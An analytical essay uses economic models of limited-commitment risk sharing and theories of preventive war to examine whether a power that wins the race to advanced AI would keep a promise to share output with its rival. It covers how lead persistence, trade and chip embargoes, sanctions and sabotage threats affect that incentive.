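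As one remedy, Forethought considers having great powers agree on terms for perhaps 20 years and then renegotiate. It warns that the new terms would reflect any gap in power that had opened since. The updating rule also shifts terms toward the stronger side, but only when that side would otherwise leave. Renegotiating on a fixed date could reopen a division that both sides would have been willing to keep.

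Ábrahám and Laczó add a common store to the model, like a village granary, that a party loses access to if it defaults. Past luck then continues to affect consumption even after a constraint binds, because it has changed the size of the store, and a larger store gives both parties more reason to stay. In survey data from Indian villages, past income affects consumption growth, as their model predicts and the version without a store does not. Past events can also continue to matter in larger groups. Bold's *Implications of Endogenous Group Formation for Efficient Risk-Sharing* lets several members leave together and go on insuring one another. What a member on the verge of leaving receives then depends on past events and on the incomes of others who are equally tempted to leave.

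## Why a lasting lead shrinks the share

A power that wins a race to advanced AI could expect to stay ahead for decades, so it would have much less reason to pay for insurance than the winner of a coin toss. How much it would still pay depends on the reversal chance, *q*, which is the probability that the leader and the laggard change places in any given year. In the coin toss, *q* is ½ because the current leader is equally likely to be ahead or behind the next year.

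Alvarez and Jermann (1998), in *Asset Pricing when Risk Sharing is Limited by Default*, say that whether any sharing is possible depends partly on how persistent incomes are, along with patience, risk aversion and the size of the swings. Extending the coin toss to a lead that persists gives a sense of how much persistence matters. The resulting figures are illustrative, not published estimates, because nobody has measured *q* for AI.

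### How the share depends on the chance of a reversal

Suppose two powers together produce one unit of output every year, and whoever is ahead could take all of it. Let *w* be the weight that the current leader puts on being ahead, counting this year and every later year, with later years discounted by β. This year has a weight of 1 − β, and the leader is certainly ahead in it. All later years together have a weight of β. If the leader keeps its lead next year, it faces the same prospects as today. If it loses the lead, it faces the laggard's prospects, where the weight on being ahead is only 1 − *w*. Therefore

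$$w=(1-\beta)+\beta\left[(1-q)w+q(1-w)\right],\qquad\text{so}\qquad w=\frac{1-\beta+\beta q}{1-\beta+2\beta q}.$$

When β is 0.95 and *q* is 1%, *w* is about 0.86.

Under the deal, whoever leads lets the other consume a share *s*. Today's leader will consume 1 − *s* when it is ahead and *s* when it is behind, so it keeps paying if

$$w\,u(1-s)+(1-w)\,u(s)\;\ge\;w\,u(1)+(1-w)\,u(0).$$

With square-root utility, the right side is just *w*. If *k* stands for (1 − *w*)/*w*, the leader is indifferent when √(1 − *s*) = 1 − *k*√*s*. Squaring both sides gives 2*k*√*s* = (1 + *k*²)*s*, and the honored share is

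$$s=\left[\frac{2k}{1+k^2}\right]^2=\left[\frac{2w(1-w)}{w^2+(1-w)^2}\right]^2,$$

capped at one half, because larger transfers would make consumption less even again. For the coin toss with β at 0.5, *w* is 0.75 and the formula gives the same 36% as before. Contracts that remember past payments would do no better, since these two powers are never level and so have no period in which to settle a debt.

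The next table uses a discount factor of 0.95 per year.

| Reversal chance per year | Average wait for a reversal | Leader's weight on being ahead | Honored share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20 years | 67% | 50% |
| 3.7% | 27 years | 71% | 50% |
| 2% | 50 years | 78% | 26% |
| 1% | 100 years | 86% | 10% |
| 0.5% | 200 years | 92% | 3% |
| 0 | never | 100% | 0 |

The split stays even as long as *q* is above about 3.7%. Below that, the share falls proportionally faster than *q*. Cutting *q* from 2% to 1% reduces the share by more than half, and when *q* is very small, each halving of *q* reduces the share to about a quarter of its previous value.

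If the chance of a reversal is 1% a year, a leader waits a century on average before it needs help, and at this β, a unit of utility a century away is worth only 0.6% of one today. The leader still shares 10% because there is nearly a 10% chance that the reversal comes within the first decade, and a leader left with nothing then would badly want the other side to keep its promise.

The honored share depends on how *q* compares with the leader's impatience. An even split requires *q* to be at least 0.71 × (1 − β)/β, which is 0.7% when β is 0.99 and 7.9% when β is 0.90. At a reversal chance of 2%, lowering β from 0.95 to 0.90 cuts the honored share from 26% to 9%. A government that expects to hold office for only a few years might well discount the future that heavily, even if the state will last for centuries.

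### If the laggard can still produce something

A defeated power would probably keep some economy of its own, which makes exclusion less of a threat, as in the coin toss. Suppose whichever side is behind can produce 5% of joint output without help. The table below shows what that side consumes under the best deal, including its own 5%, for three levels of risk aversion, with β again at 0.95.

| Reversal chance per year | Square root (γ = ½) | Logarithm (γ = 1) | −1/*c* (γ = 2) |
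|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 9% | 49% | 50% |
| 1% | 5% | 28% | 50% |
| 0.5% | 5% | 12% | 50% |
| 0.1% | 5% | 5% | 26% |
| 0 | 5% | 5% | 5% |

An entry of 5% means that the leader transfers nothing. With square-root utility, transfers stop once *q* falls below about 1.6%. With logarithmic utility they continue down to about 0.3%, and at γ = 2 down to about 0.015%. If *f* is the fraction of output that the laggard can produce alone, the leader pays nothing when

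$$\frac{\beta q}{1-\beta+\beta q}\;\le\;\left(\frac{f}{1-f}\right)^{\gamma}.$$

The left side is the weight the leader puts on being behind, divided by its weight on being ahead. The right side is the value of a first unit to a party that is ahead, divided by its value to a party that is behind. All four of Alvarez and Jermann's conditions appear here: patience (β), persistence (*q*), the size of the swings (*f*) and risk aversion (γ).

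How much a leader shares depends heavily on its risk aversion. At a reversal chance of 0.5%, a leader with γ = 2 would keep to an even split, while one with γ = ½ would share nothing. A leadership that mainly wants to be safe might therefore keep sharing through a very long lead. One that wants as many resources as possible would stop much earlier, and would also be more likely to race hard for the lead.

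### When the lead can never be reversed

When *q* is zero, *w* is 1 and the leader puts no weight on ever being behind. It gains nothing from insurance, so it will not give up anything today, however patient or risk-averse it is. If *q* is positive, enough patience can restore sharing. For example, with square-root utility and a laggard who has nothing, a reversal chance of 0.1% supports an even split if β is at least about 0.9986.

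Ligon and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that every state of the world has a positive probability of following every other. They note that it would be enough for each state to be eventually reachable from any other. A runaway lead breaks even this weaker condition, because once one side has won, it can never fall behind again. Results that depend on states recurring, such as the finding that patient parties eventually insure each other fully, therefore do not apply.

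If both sides foresee that the winner will default, the promise is also worthless before the race. In Forethought's example, each side's expected utility would then stay at 2 instead of rising to about 3.7. The decisive strategic advantage that makes an early deal so attractive in that example also removes the winner's reason to honor it, unless some penalty for default would still apply despite a runaway lead.

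Sharing during the race can unravel too. Suppose the lead changes hands from year to year, but everyone knows that whoever is ahead in ten years will stay ahead forever. The leader in year ten will pay nothing, whatever has happened before. The leader in year nine therefore gains nothing by paying, and the same is true in year eight and every earlier year. Ligon and colleagues point out that direct penalties would stop this unraveling. They also note that the households in their model don't have to live forever, as long as they believe the arrangement might continue.

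Some sharing can therefore survive if nobody knows when, or whether, the lead will become permanent, but the payments stop once it does. Suppose there is a 5% chance each year that the lead becomes permanent, and otherwise a 2% chance that the two sides change places. Future insurance is worth having only if the lead stays reversible, so the leader in effect multiplies β by 0.95. With square-root utility and a laggard who has nothing, this lowers the honored share from 26% to about 9%.

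### Why the trailing side may fight first

A closely related problem appears in theories of war. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why states would fight when fighting is costly and some settlement would leave both better off. One of his answers is that they may be unable to trust each other to keep to the settlement, even if neither side has secrets or is unsure what the other wants.

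In his model of preventive war, state A is growing stronger and state B is in relative decline. Each period, A demands a share of a prize, and B either accepts or goes to war. The winner of a war has its way forever. A's chance of winning is *p*₁ now and *p*₂ from the next period on. If *c* is B's cost of fighting, B attacks immediately when

$$\beta p_2-p_1>c\,(1-\beta)^2.$$

Suppose the prize is worth 1 per year and β is 0.95, so that having all of it forever is worth 20. B has an even chance of winning a war today but only a 10% chance from next year on, and a war reduces each side's payoff by 1. Fighting today is worth 10 − 1 = 9 to B. If B waits, A can give it at most the whole prize this year. From next year, A will give B just enough to keep it from fighting, which is 5% of the prize per year. Waiting is therefore worth at most 1.95 to B. Both sides would prefer a permanent even split,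 worth 10 to each, over war today, but A can't be held to that split once it is stronger.

In this model, B attacks because it fears what Fearon describes as the peace a declining state will have to accept once its rival has grown stronger, not because it expects A to attack later. An AI laggard could be in the same position, even if the leader had no plan to harm it.

Robert Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) gives a more general condition. A peaceful bargain must fail if one side's power grows by more in a single period than the bargaining surplus, which is the whole prize minus what the two sides could secure by fighting. In the example, A could secure 9 by fighting now or 17 by fighting next year. The 17 is worth 16.15 today, so A's position improves by 7.15. That is more than the surplus of 20 − 9 − 9 = 2, so the bargain fails.

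The speed of the change matters as well as its size. If A's chance of winning rose steadily from 50% to 90% over ten years, the two sides could agree to give B 95% of the prize for those ten years and 15% afterward. Neither side would ever do better by fighting, and the deal would be worth about 9.4 to B at the outset. When power shifts within a year, A has no time to give B such a large share first.

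Fearon's main historical example is the outbreak of the First World War. German leaders feared that Russia's growing army would soon let it press harder in the Balkans, where Austria's stability was at stake. Russia might have gained by promising restraint, but Fearon argues that nobody could have enforced such a promise, so it was not worth proposing. In his view, this problem made German leaders more willing to risk war. He does not claim that it caused the war by itself, since they seem to have hoped that Russia would back down.

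Repeated dealings don't sustain cooperation if a party that loses once can never take part again. Fearon compares this to two gunslingers, each of whom would rather live in peace than fight a duel but would most like to shoot the other in the back. A dead victim cannot retaliate, so the threat of retaliation cannot deter either of them, however much they value the future. A runaway lead in AI likewise makes the laggard's threat to withhold help later ineffective, even if the laggard survives.

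A rival that could regain the lead but probably won't also has only a weak threat. *The Inefficient Use of Power* (Powell 2004) reviews Rui de Figueiredo's model of two political parties, in which chance determines who holds office. The party in office can respect the other's policy or overturn it. A party gets 1 when only its own policy is in force, 0 when only its rival's is, and something in between when both are. A party can punish its rival for overturning a policy only by overturning one in return, and it must be in office to do so. If both parties are very patient and one governs 90% of the time, that party will respect its rival's policy only if having both policies in force is worth more than 0.9 to it.

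In de Figueiredo's model, the weak party responds by using its time in office to make its policy hard to repeal, even though this makes the policy less effective. Powell reports that de Figueiredo found support for this in the timing of American states' adoption of the line-item veto, which can help those in control of a legislature protect their policies.

A leader in AI would have a similar motive, because the fear of a reversal that keeps it sharing also gives it a reason to make reversals impossible. In the illustration with square-root utility and a reversal chance of 2%, the honored share leaves the leader exactly as well off as it would be on its own, with an average utility of 0.78 per year. A permanent lead would give it a utility of 1. It would therefore give up as much as 39% of all future output to make its lead permanent, if it could do so before its rival responded.

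Chadefaux (2011) asks in *Bargaining over power* why a rising state would not avoid the problem by limiting its own future strength, as states do when they accept demilitarized zones. For AI powers, this would mean deliberately keeping *q* above zero.

### Will an AI lead last?

Past technological leads are only a rough guide to how long an AI lead would last, because AI may help its owner build better AI. In the RAND report *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma (2026) models when a head start in artificial general intelligence would fade and when it would grow, assuming that such systems can do any work that people can.

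The model has a leader and a follower, which could be countries or blocs. It tracks the gaps between them in the quality of their AI, in how widely they use it, and in the hardware available to run it. The quality gap, Δ*x*, changes as follows:

$$\frac{d\,\Delta x}{dt}=\phi+\lambda_x\,\Delta x+b\,\Delta z.$$

Here φ is the leader's temporary head start, and Δ*z* is the gap in AI use, as far as hardware allows. The coefficient *b* measures how much a bloc learns from using its AI. If λ*ₓ* is negative, the follower tends to catch up by copying and doing its own research. If λ*ₓ* is positive, better AI speeds up further progress and the gap grows faster as it widens, a process often called an intelligence explosion.

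A gap can also grow when λ*ₓ* is negative. Better AI leads to wider use, and wider use yields lessons that improve the AI. As long as hardware is plentiful, the gap widens if the strength of this loop exceeds that of the forces closing it:

$$b\,\rho>\lambda_x\lambda_z.$$

The coefficient ρ measures how much improvements in AI increase its use, and λ*_z* measures how quickly the gap in use closes by itself. In one of Sytsma's scenarios, *b* and ρ are both 0.9 and the two catch-up rates are both −0.2, so the left side, 0.81, exceeds the right side, 0.04. In another, AI progress stalls, the left side is 0.005 and the right side is 0.0625, and the two blocs return to parity. When hardware is scarce, a leader can still widen its lead by spending its extra income on more hardware.

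Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with parameters drawn from wide ranges and head starts of 3, 6, 12 or 24 months. In about a fifth of them, the model's feedbacks were weak enough for the gap to close. In about half, the leader's income was at least 100 times the follower's after 20 years. In the rest, the gap also reinforced itself but grew slowly, and the leader was only about 30% richer on average at the end.

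The length of the head start had almost no effect on whether the gap would close, which happened in 20% to 24% of runs at every length. A longer head start mainly made a growing gap more likely to become extreme within 20 years. With fast-moving capital, the share of runs that reached a 100-fold gap rose from 46% for a 3-month head start to 62% for a 24-month one.

Most of the divergence comes directly from an assumption about self-improvement, so these frequencies should not be read as the odds of a runaway lead. Sytsma draws λ*ₓ* evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, which makes it positive in five-eighths of the draws, and within the ranges chosen for the other parameters, a positive value always makes the gap grow. The upper limit of 0.50 is based on a published estimate that automating AI research would make software progress several times faster. To derive 0.50 from that estimate, Sytsma assumes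 that half of software progress matters for the quality of a bloc's technology and that a quarter of the speedup stays with the leader.

The simulations are more informative about how a lead becomes extreme. Of the 2,024 runs with a 100-fold gap, 1,942 had a positive λ*ₓ* and took about ten years on average to reach that gap. Another 80 came from reinvesting income in hardware, and only two from the loop between use and learning alone. Extreme leads therefore rarely occurred without an intelligence explosion in these simulations, although a lasting lead does not require one.

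The cause of the gap also affects what the follower can do about it. Sytsma reran the extreme cases with the follower acting once the leader was five times richer. A moderately strong policy of restricting the leader's chips, supply chains and infrastructure prevented a 100-fold gap in 67.5% of the cases without AI self-improvement but in only 6% of those with it. If AI speeds up its own development, a follower that waits until it is far behind has little chance of reversing the gap.

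These results don't give a value of *q* directly, because the model has no random breakthroughs. The follower can catch up but has no way to overtake the leader. If gaps close, chance could put either side ahead next, and *q* might be several percent a year or more, which would be enough for an even split in the first table, whereas if gaps widen, *q* would be close to zero. Sytsma does not claim that such dominance is permanent, and notes that if catching up became easier as the gap grew, the gap could settle at a very large but finite size. The model also leaves out alliances and loss of control over AI systems, either of which could upset a lead.

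Even a tiny chance of reversal could matter if the gap were large enough. A 100-fold gap would leave the laggard with about 1% of joint output, a much worse fallback than 5%. With logarithmic utility and a 0.5% chance of reversal, the leader would let the laggard consume 25% of joint output, compared with 12% when the fallback is 5%. With the 100-fold gap and a 0.1% chance of reversal, the laggard's share would drop to 3%, and below a chance of about 0.05% the leader would transfer nothing.

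The latest evidence on frontier models does not settle which of these worlds we are in. Ahmed reported that Chinese models might fall nine months behind. That lag is between two of the head starts Sytsma simulated, and in the simulations gaps closed about as often after a short head start as after a long one. Sytsma recommends watching the feedbacks instead, such as how quickly AI use is spreading, how much income goes into new hardware and how much developers learn from deployment.

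A leader would face the same uncertainty after winning. Suppose it thinks there is an even chance that its lead is permanent, and that otherwise the chance of a reversal is 5% a year. A first reversal would prove that leads can change hands, and the two sides would then split output evenly. With square-root utility, β at 0.95 and a laggard who has nothing, the leader would honor a share of 33% in the first year. Each year without a reversal would make it more confident that its lead is permanent, so the share would fall to 25% after ten years, 18% after twenty and 5% after fifty.

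## What going it alone would cost the leader

A selfish leader that is certain to stay ahead doesn't need insurance, so only direct penalties for breaking its word can make sharing worthwhile. For example, customers could stop trading with it, suppliers could withhold chips, or its rival could sabotage its data centers.

### The share that a penalty can support

Suppose that leaving the agreement costs the leader a fraction κ of its output every year, starting at once and lasting forever, and that the laggard produces nothing. The leader consumes 1 − *s* each year if it pays and 1 − κ if it leaves, so it pays as long as

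$$\frac{u(1-s)}{1-\beta}\;\ge\;\frac{u(1-\kappa)}{1-\beta},\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad s\le\kappa.$$

The honored share is therefore κ. Neither patience nor risk aversion affects it, because anyone who prefers more to less would rather keep 85% of output than 80%. A laggard with its own output can receive at most a fraction κ of the leader's output on top of that.

A penalty that ends after *T* years supports less. With logarithmic utility, the leader is indifferent when ln(1 − *s*) equals (1 − β^*T*) ln(1 − κ), which gives

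$$s=1-(1-\kappa)^{\,1-\beta^{T}}.$$

The table uses β = 0.95.

| How long the loss lasts | Share supported by a 20% loss | Share supported by a 50% loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.1% | 3.4% |
| 5 years | 4.9% | 14.5% |
| 10 years | 8.6% | 24.3% |
| 20 years | 13.3% | 35.9% |
| Forever | 20% | 50% |

Risk aversion slightly increases how much the leader would share, because a risk-averse leader would rather lose a little every year than a lot for ten years. A leader facing a 20% loss for ten years would share up to 8.0% when γ is 0 and up to 9.1% when γ is 2.

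If the lead could still be reversed, penalties and insurance would reinforce each other. If the leader has square-root utility, the laggard has nothing and the chance of reversal is 1% per year, insurance alone supports a share of about 10%. A permanent 10% penalty would support the same share if there were no chance of reversal. Together they support 24%, because the leader still gets back part of each payment beyond the first 10% as better insurance, so the same penalty supports more sharing.

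### Lost trade

Trade economists often use two numbers to estimate how much real income a country would lose by closing its borders. One is *d*, the fraction of its spending that goes to domestic goods. The other is the trade elasticity, *e*, which measures how readily buyers switch between domestic and foreign suppliers when prices change. The fraction of real income lost is 1 − *d*^(1/*e*). A country that spends 90% of its income on domestic goods would lose about 2% if the elasticity were 5, and 10% if foreign goods were so hard to replace that the elasticity was only 1.

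Studies of recent tariffs also suggest that a large economy can restrict trade at modest cost. Fajgelbaum and Khandelwal (2026) estimate that the increase in average US tariffs from 2.4% to 9.6% in 2025 changed American welfare by between −0.13% and +0.10% of GDP, because gains in income and tariff revenue roughly offset consumers' losses. *Fiscal Limits to Protectionism* (2026) estimates a larger US loss of $110 billion, or about 0.4% of GDP, and finds that when other countries retaliate, US losses grow with the number of trading partners. A complete embargo would cost more than these tariffs did, especially if many countries joined it.

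They would lose from it as well. The same study estimates foreign losses from the 2025 trade war at $394 billion, though spread across a larger combined economy. After an AI windfall, the losses could become extremely unequal. If a leader were 100 times richer than its follower and each split its spending between the two in proportion to their output, the leader would spend 99% of its income at home. With a trade elasticity of 5, ending trade would then cost the leader 0.2% of its real income and the follower 60%. The follower would have a grievance, but if it ended trade in response, it would mainly hurt itself.

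### Chips

Advanced chips are much harder to replace than the average import. Taiwan's chip industry alone has more than 300 companies covering design, fabrication, packaging and testing, according to the Stimson Center's *All-In on AI*. Higher chip prices alone would do noticeable damage. *Economic Consequences of Section 232 Tariffs on Semiconductor Imports* (2026), from the Washington think tank ITIF, models a 50% tariff on imported chips and estimates that the United States would lose growth worth 0.40% of GDP in the first year and 1.94% in the tenth.

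The available figures for a sudden loss of supply come from studies of a conflict over Taiwan. Bloomberg Economics estimates that a US–China war would cost 6.6% of American GDP and 11% of Chinese GDP in its first year (Insurance Journal, 2026). A 2022 report for the Semiconductor Industry Association warned of losses of 11% for the United States and 16% for China from a blockade of the island (*The New York Times*, relayed by Finviz).

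The next table converts the American losses into honored shares, assuming logarithmic utility and β = 0.95. The five-year figure is a guess at how long a leader would need to build its own plants.

| Event | Loss to the United States | Share supported if the loss lasts five years | Share supported if it lasts forever |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 trade war | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.4% |
| 50% chip tariff (tenth-year loss) | 1.9% | 0.4% | 1.9% |
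| War over Taiwan | 6.6% | 1.5% | 6.6% |
| Blockade of Taiwan | 11% | 2.6% | 11% |

The war estimate includes the collapse of shipping, markets and trade between the two blocs, so it probably overstates what a leader would lose from a chip embargo alone. But an economy that ran mostly on AI would depend on chips more than today's economies do.

Even a 2.6% share could be worth having. In Forethought's example, the loser would get 260 of the 10,000 units instead of 1. Each side's expected utility before the race would rise from 2 to 3.2, a gain about 70% as large as the gain from an even split.

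It is unclear whether anyone would impose such an embargo. If the United States led and stopped sharing with China, Taiwan would have to cut off a major customer and military backer for Beijing's benefit. If China led, Washington and its allies could withhold chips, but they already restrict sales of the most advanced ones. Those restrictions give China no reason to keep its promise, because they apply whether or not it does. An embargo threat can deter default only if the countries making it still supply something they could withhold.

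AI would also make an embargo hurt more at first, by raising the demand for chips, but later it could make an embargo hurt less, by helping the leader design and manufacture its own. Sytsma's simulations of chip restrictions suggest that a follower that waits to impose an embargo could be too late.

### Sanctions on another's behalf

Other governments could add to the laggard's embargo by promising to sanction whichever side defaults. Forethought doubts that one-off sanctions would be enough, and the formula for temporary penalties supports that doubt. Even a sanction that cut the leader's output by a fifth for a year would support a share of only 1.1%.

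Longer sanctions would support more sharing, but the countries imposing them would have to forgo trade with the richest economy in the world year after year to enforce a promise made to another country. The leader could also pay them to stop. If the sanctions cost it 10% of output, it would give up almost that much to end them. Part of the windfall would then be shared, but with the countries imposing the sanctions rather than the laggard the sanctions were meant to help.

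### Sabotage

A laggard that cannot hurt the leader by withholding trade might still hurt it by attacking its AI systems. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that the threat of such attacks will deter states from seeking AI dominance, a standoff the authors call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. A state that saw a rival bidding for dominance could disrupt the effort with cyberattacks and, if those failed, strike the rival's data centers.

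Sabotage could be a much larger penalty than lost trade, but it may fail. If an attack has probability π of permanently destroying a fraction *D* of the leader's output, a leader with logarithmic utility will honor a share of up to 1 − (1 − *D*)^π. With a 30% chance of losing half its output, the leader will honor a share of up to about 19%. If better defenses lower that chance to 5%, the share falls to 3.4%.

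The laggard also has a better reason to carry out this threat than to impose an embargo, since a successful attack could reopen the race. But the leader could hit back, perhaps with far greater force. Forethought suggests that both sides might agree early on to leave themselves open to attack, and compares this to the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited defenses so that neither superpower could strike without fear of retaliation. Either side would then need a much larger lead before defaulting made sense. Forethought worries that if a power can secretly accumulate what it needs to break away, its rival may not know that it should attack until the attack would fail.

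A laggard that expects to lose its power to do damage should collect payments while it has that power. Suppose the laggard could permanently destroy 20% of the leader's output at any time in the next ten years, but not after that. A leader with logarithmic utility and β at 0.95 would pay up to 43% of output a year for those ten years to avoid the attack, and nothing afterward. The limit of κ applies to a share paid forever. When the threat will soon expire, the leader will temporarily pay more than κ because it can keep all its output afterward.

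### Reputation and resistance at home

Breaking a treaty could also damage a government's standing with allies and provoke opposition from courts, voters or its own armed forces. These consequences are hard to express as a fraction of output. If they amount to a fixed loss of utility, such as disgrace, the amount a leader would pay to avoid them also depends on how rich it is.

A community's penalties can work when a member still needs its neighbors. Bold and Dercon, in *Insurance Companies of the Poor*, study Ethiopian funeral societies, whose members insure one another against the cost of burials. In their model, groups can fine members, and the more power a community has to enforce its rules, the better the insurance. A government today is in a somewhat similar position, because it needs workers, officials and soldiers who could refuse to go along with a default. If AI systems did most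 of their work, that refusal would harm the government less. Foreign goodwill would also matter less to a state with a decisive advantage.

### Leaving with partners

So far we have assumed that the leader leaves alone. Its fallback is better if it can take others along, and even a slightly better fallback can noticeably reduce what a party will share. *Sharing Risk Efficiently under Suboptimal Punishments for Defection* (Saunders, 2007) gives an example in which two parties with logarithmic utility take turns earning two-thirds and one-third of the total, and β is 0.75. If a defaulter faces permanent exclusion, the parties can sustain an even split. If the defaulter instead gets a poor deal, under which whoever earns more keeps 64.2% of the total rather than the 66.7% it would have alone, they can no longer sustain an even split, and the party with the smaller income can consume at most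 45% of the total.

With only two parties, the victim can refuse such concessions by demanding the terms that are best for itself. Bold points out that this solution does not extend easily to larger groups, because any subset of the members could go back to insuring one another. Genicot and Ray built their theory around this possibility. In their model, each of *n* identical people independently has a high income with probability *p* and a low one otherwise. Once incomes are known, those with high ones can refuse to pay and form a smaller group. This threat is credible only if the smaller group could itself survive further desertions, so Genicot and Ray test pairs first, then groups of three, and so on.

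If members could leave only one at a time, larger groups would always be easier to sustain. Let θ be the percentage by which an extra unit is worth more to an unlucky member than to a lucky one, written as a fraction. A group can then hold together if

$$\theta>\frac{1-\beta}{\beta\,p\,(1-p^{\,n-1})}.$$

The right side falls as *n* grows, because a lucky member of a large group can nearly always find someone who needs help. When β is 0.83 and *p* is 0.4, the threshold is 0.85 for a pair and 0.51 for a group of ten.

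Joint desertion reverses this. Each new member improves the insurance by less than the one before, so a group of some size *m* already has nearly all the available benefit. Suppose a group of *m* is stable. In a much larger group, whenever at least *m* people are lucky, *m* of them can leave together and lose almost nothing, so the others can get almost nothing from them. If the group is large enough, at least *m* members are lucky nearly every time, so hardly anyone ever pays and members are scarcely better off than living alone. Genicot and Ray conclude that stable groups have a maximum size, even though people would like to insure one another as widely as possible.

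They illustrate the loss with ten people who each earn either 2 or 3, with γ at 1.6 and the values of β and *p* just given. Full insurance among all ten counts as 100%.

| Group size | Gain if only individuals can leave | Gain if subgroups can leave too |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 50% | 38% |
| 4 | 61% | no stable deal |
| 10 | 85% | no stable deal |

The ten would split into three groups of three and leave one person out, for an average gain of 34%. Even the groups of three would do worse than before, because they would have to treat a lucky pair well enough to keep it from leaving.

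Treating equally lucky members unequally can keep some groups together. In another of their examples, three people each earn either 1.9 or 3.1, and if equally lucky members must pay equal amounts, only pairs are stable. The group of three survives if, whenever two are lucky, it picks one of them at random to pay 0.33 and has the other pay only 0.13. Satisfying one of the two is enough to prevent a joint desertion, because the member who pays 0.13 would be worse off leaving with the other, who cannot gain by leaving alone.

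Bold and Broer (2015), in *Risk-Sharing in Village Economies Revisited*, extended the theory to contracts with memory and to incomes that persist from year to year. Calculating every possible coalition is impractical for a whole village, so they assume that a defector lives alone for one period and then joins the richest people who could form a stable group with it. They applied the model to three Indian villages, with samples of 31 to 37 households each. With logarithmic utility and a discount factor of 0.9, only pairs are stable. When they choose preferences to fit the data, the predicted groups are still very small. In a later summary, VoxEU's *Economic risk sharing revisited*, they put the size at four or five households.

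Outside help can also make small groups smaller. In one of the villages, the predicted group shrinks from four households to three when a redistributive tax rises from zero to 10%, because each household needs the others less. The tax smooths incomes, but the smaller group smooths consumption less than the larger one did. An international fund for countries that lose out from AI could have a similar side effect on any private deals among them.

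Unlike these villages, a race to advanced AI may have only one winner, in which case there would be no group of equally lucky members to leave together. But the winner might still need a few of the others, and it would try to take those few with it.

### The leader, its supplier and its rival

Suppose A has a permanent lead, B makes most of A's chips, and C is the rival that lost. All three signed a deal that promises B and C a share of A's output. If A defaults and B and C both stop cooperating, A loses 20% of its output forever. By the earlier rule, B and C can together receive at most 20% of A's output.

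A and B could also default on C together. C supplies little that A needs, so A would lose only 2%. If C's share were 10%, A and B would gain 8% of output to divide between them. Preventing this requires keeping C's share to 2% or less. B would have little reason to fear being dropped next, since A would lose another 18% by dropping B.

The ceilings depend on what C can supply, and the following table compares three cases.

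| What C supplies | A's loss if it leaves with B | A's loss if it leaves with C | Most that C can receive | Most that B and C can receive together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little that A needs | 2% | 18% | 2% | 20% |
| The same chips as B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Something B's factories cannot do without | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |

In the second case, A would lose 20% if it lost both suppliers, but it needs only one. A can always offer one supplier a little more to help cut out the other, so neither has a secure claim to anything. Genicot and Ray point out that if A can always swap B for C and back again, neither partnership looks safe, so A's threat to switch is not credible. In one of their solutions, everyone comes to regard one partnership as lasting. If that is A's partnership with B, B could receive as much as 20% and C would still get nothing.

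In the first and third cases, A gives up as much as 20% of its output under the deal, but C's position is very different. A rival that wants the leader to honor its share cannot rely on another country's chips for leverage if that country would willingly settle with the leader. The rival must have something of its own to withhold, be able to do damage, or make itself indispensable to the leader's suppliers.

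### When defectors can find another insurer

Defectors might also turn to someone outside the agreement. Krueger and Uhlig (2005), in *Competitive Risk Sharing Contracts with One-Sided Commitment*, model an extreme case in which customers can leave an insurer at any time and immediately sign with a competitor, at no cost and with no damage to their reputation. Insurance survives even without the threat of exclusion because customers pay up front. A customer who leaves forfeits what it has already paid and has to pay again to join another insurer.

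How much insurance lasts depends on how much more patient insurers are than customers. If insurers and customers value the future equally, customers are fully insured in the long run. If insurers are somewhat more patient, insurance is partial, and if they are much more patient, there is none. In the model, interest rates are low when insurers are patient, so money paid in advance buys little cover later, and impatient customers would rather spend it now.

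In the coin toss from earlier sections, with square-root utility and β at 0.5, such an insurer would end the deal between the two rivals if it were risk-neutral, as patient as they are and always kept its word. It could take all of the winner's current and future income and pay it a constant 75% of the pie. The insurer would gain 25% of the pie in the first period, lose an average of 25% in each later one, and break even at this discount factor. The contract is worth 1.73 to the winner. No deal with its rival can match that, because the best one for the winner, in which the winner of each toss gives the loser 10%, is worth only 1.58.

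Before the first toss, both rivals are worse off for having this option. Each can expect a total utility of 1.15, compared with 1.4 under the 36% deal, because a party that starts by losing has nothing to pay an insurer with and stays uninsured until its first win.

Krueger and Uhlig's insurers can be trusted because the law holds them to their contracts. No state is legally bound in this way, and a power that had won the AI race would struggle to find an outsider rich enough to insure it anyway. Smaller countries are more likely to have a choice of partners. If two blocs compete for members, a country expelled from one for not paying its share could join the other, so the threat of expulsion would do little to make it pay.

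## Whether rapid growth makes sharing cheaper

The calculations so far assume constant joint output, but advanced AI could multiply it many times. One hopeful argument is that such growth would make the enforcement problem much easier, because a leader with a thousand times today's resources could give half away and hardly notice.

### The argument from abundance

The best-known version comes from the engineer Eric Drexler's *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* (2018). "Paretotopia" is his name for the range of outcomes in which every party gains a great deal. He assumes that utility is roughly logarithmic and expects AI to expand resources perhaps a thousandfold, soon enough for leaders to weigh the whole expansion in one decision. He also assumes that anyone who tries to take everything will meet resistance and may lose. Finally, he thinks new defensive systems could keep each side safe while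 the other grows rich. He concludes that, under these conditions, each party does best by aiming for a division the others find reasonably fair.

Suppose two powers each hold half of a pie of size 1, and the pie then grows. The table shows a power's gain in utility over today, in base-10 logarithms. The last row assumes that a power that tries to take 90% and fails is left with its present half unit.

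| | Pie grows by 50% | Pie grows 1,000-fold |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from an even split | 0.176 | 3.000 |
| Gain from taking 90% | 0.431 | 3.255 |
| Risk of failure above which taking 90% is not worth trying | 59% | 8% |

A power whose share of the pie falls from 50% to 10% ends up worse off than today if the pie grows by only half, but with 200 times what it started with if the pie grows a thousandfold.

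However, taking 90% instead of half adds 0.255 in both columns, so with logarithmic utility, a larger total does not reduce the gain from taking a larger share. Drexler concedes this in a later essay, also called *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*. He compares someone whose yearly resources could rise from $100,000 to $200,000 with someone choosing between $100 million and $200 million. A logarithmic function values the two doublings equally, but he thinks most people would care far more about the first. He infers that the value of an outcome depends on people's circumstances when they choose, and that his argument requires a single decision made before the expansion.

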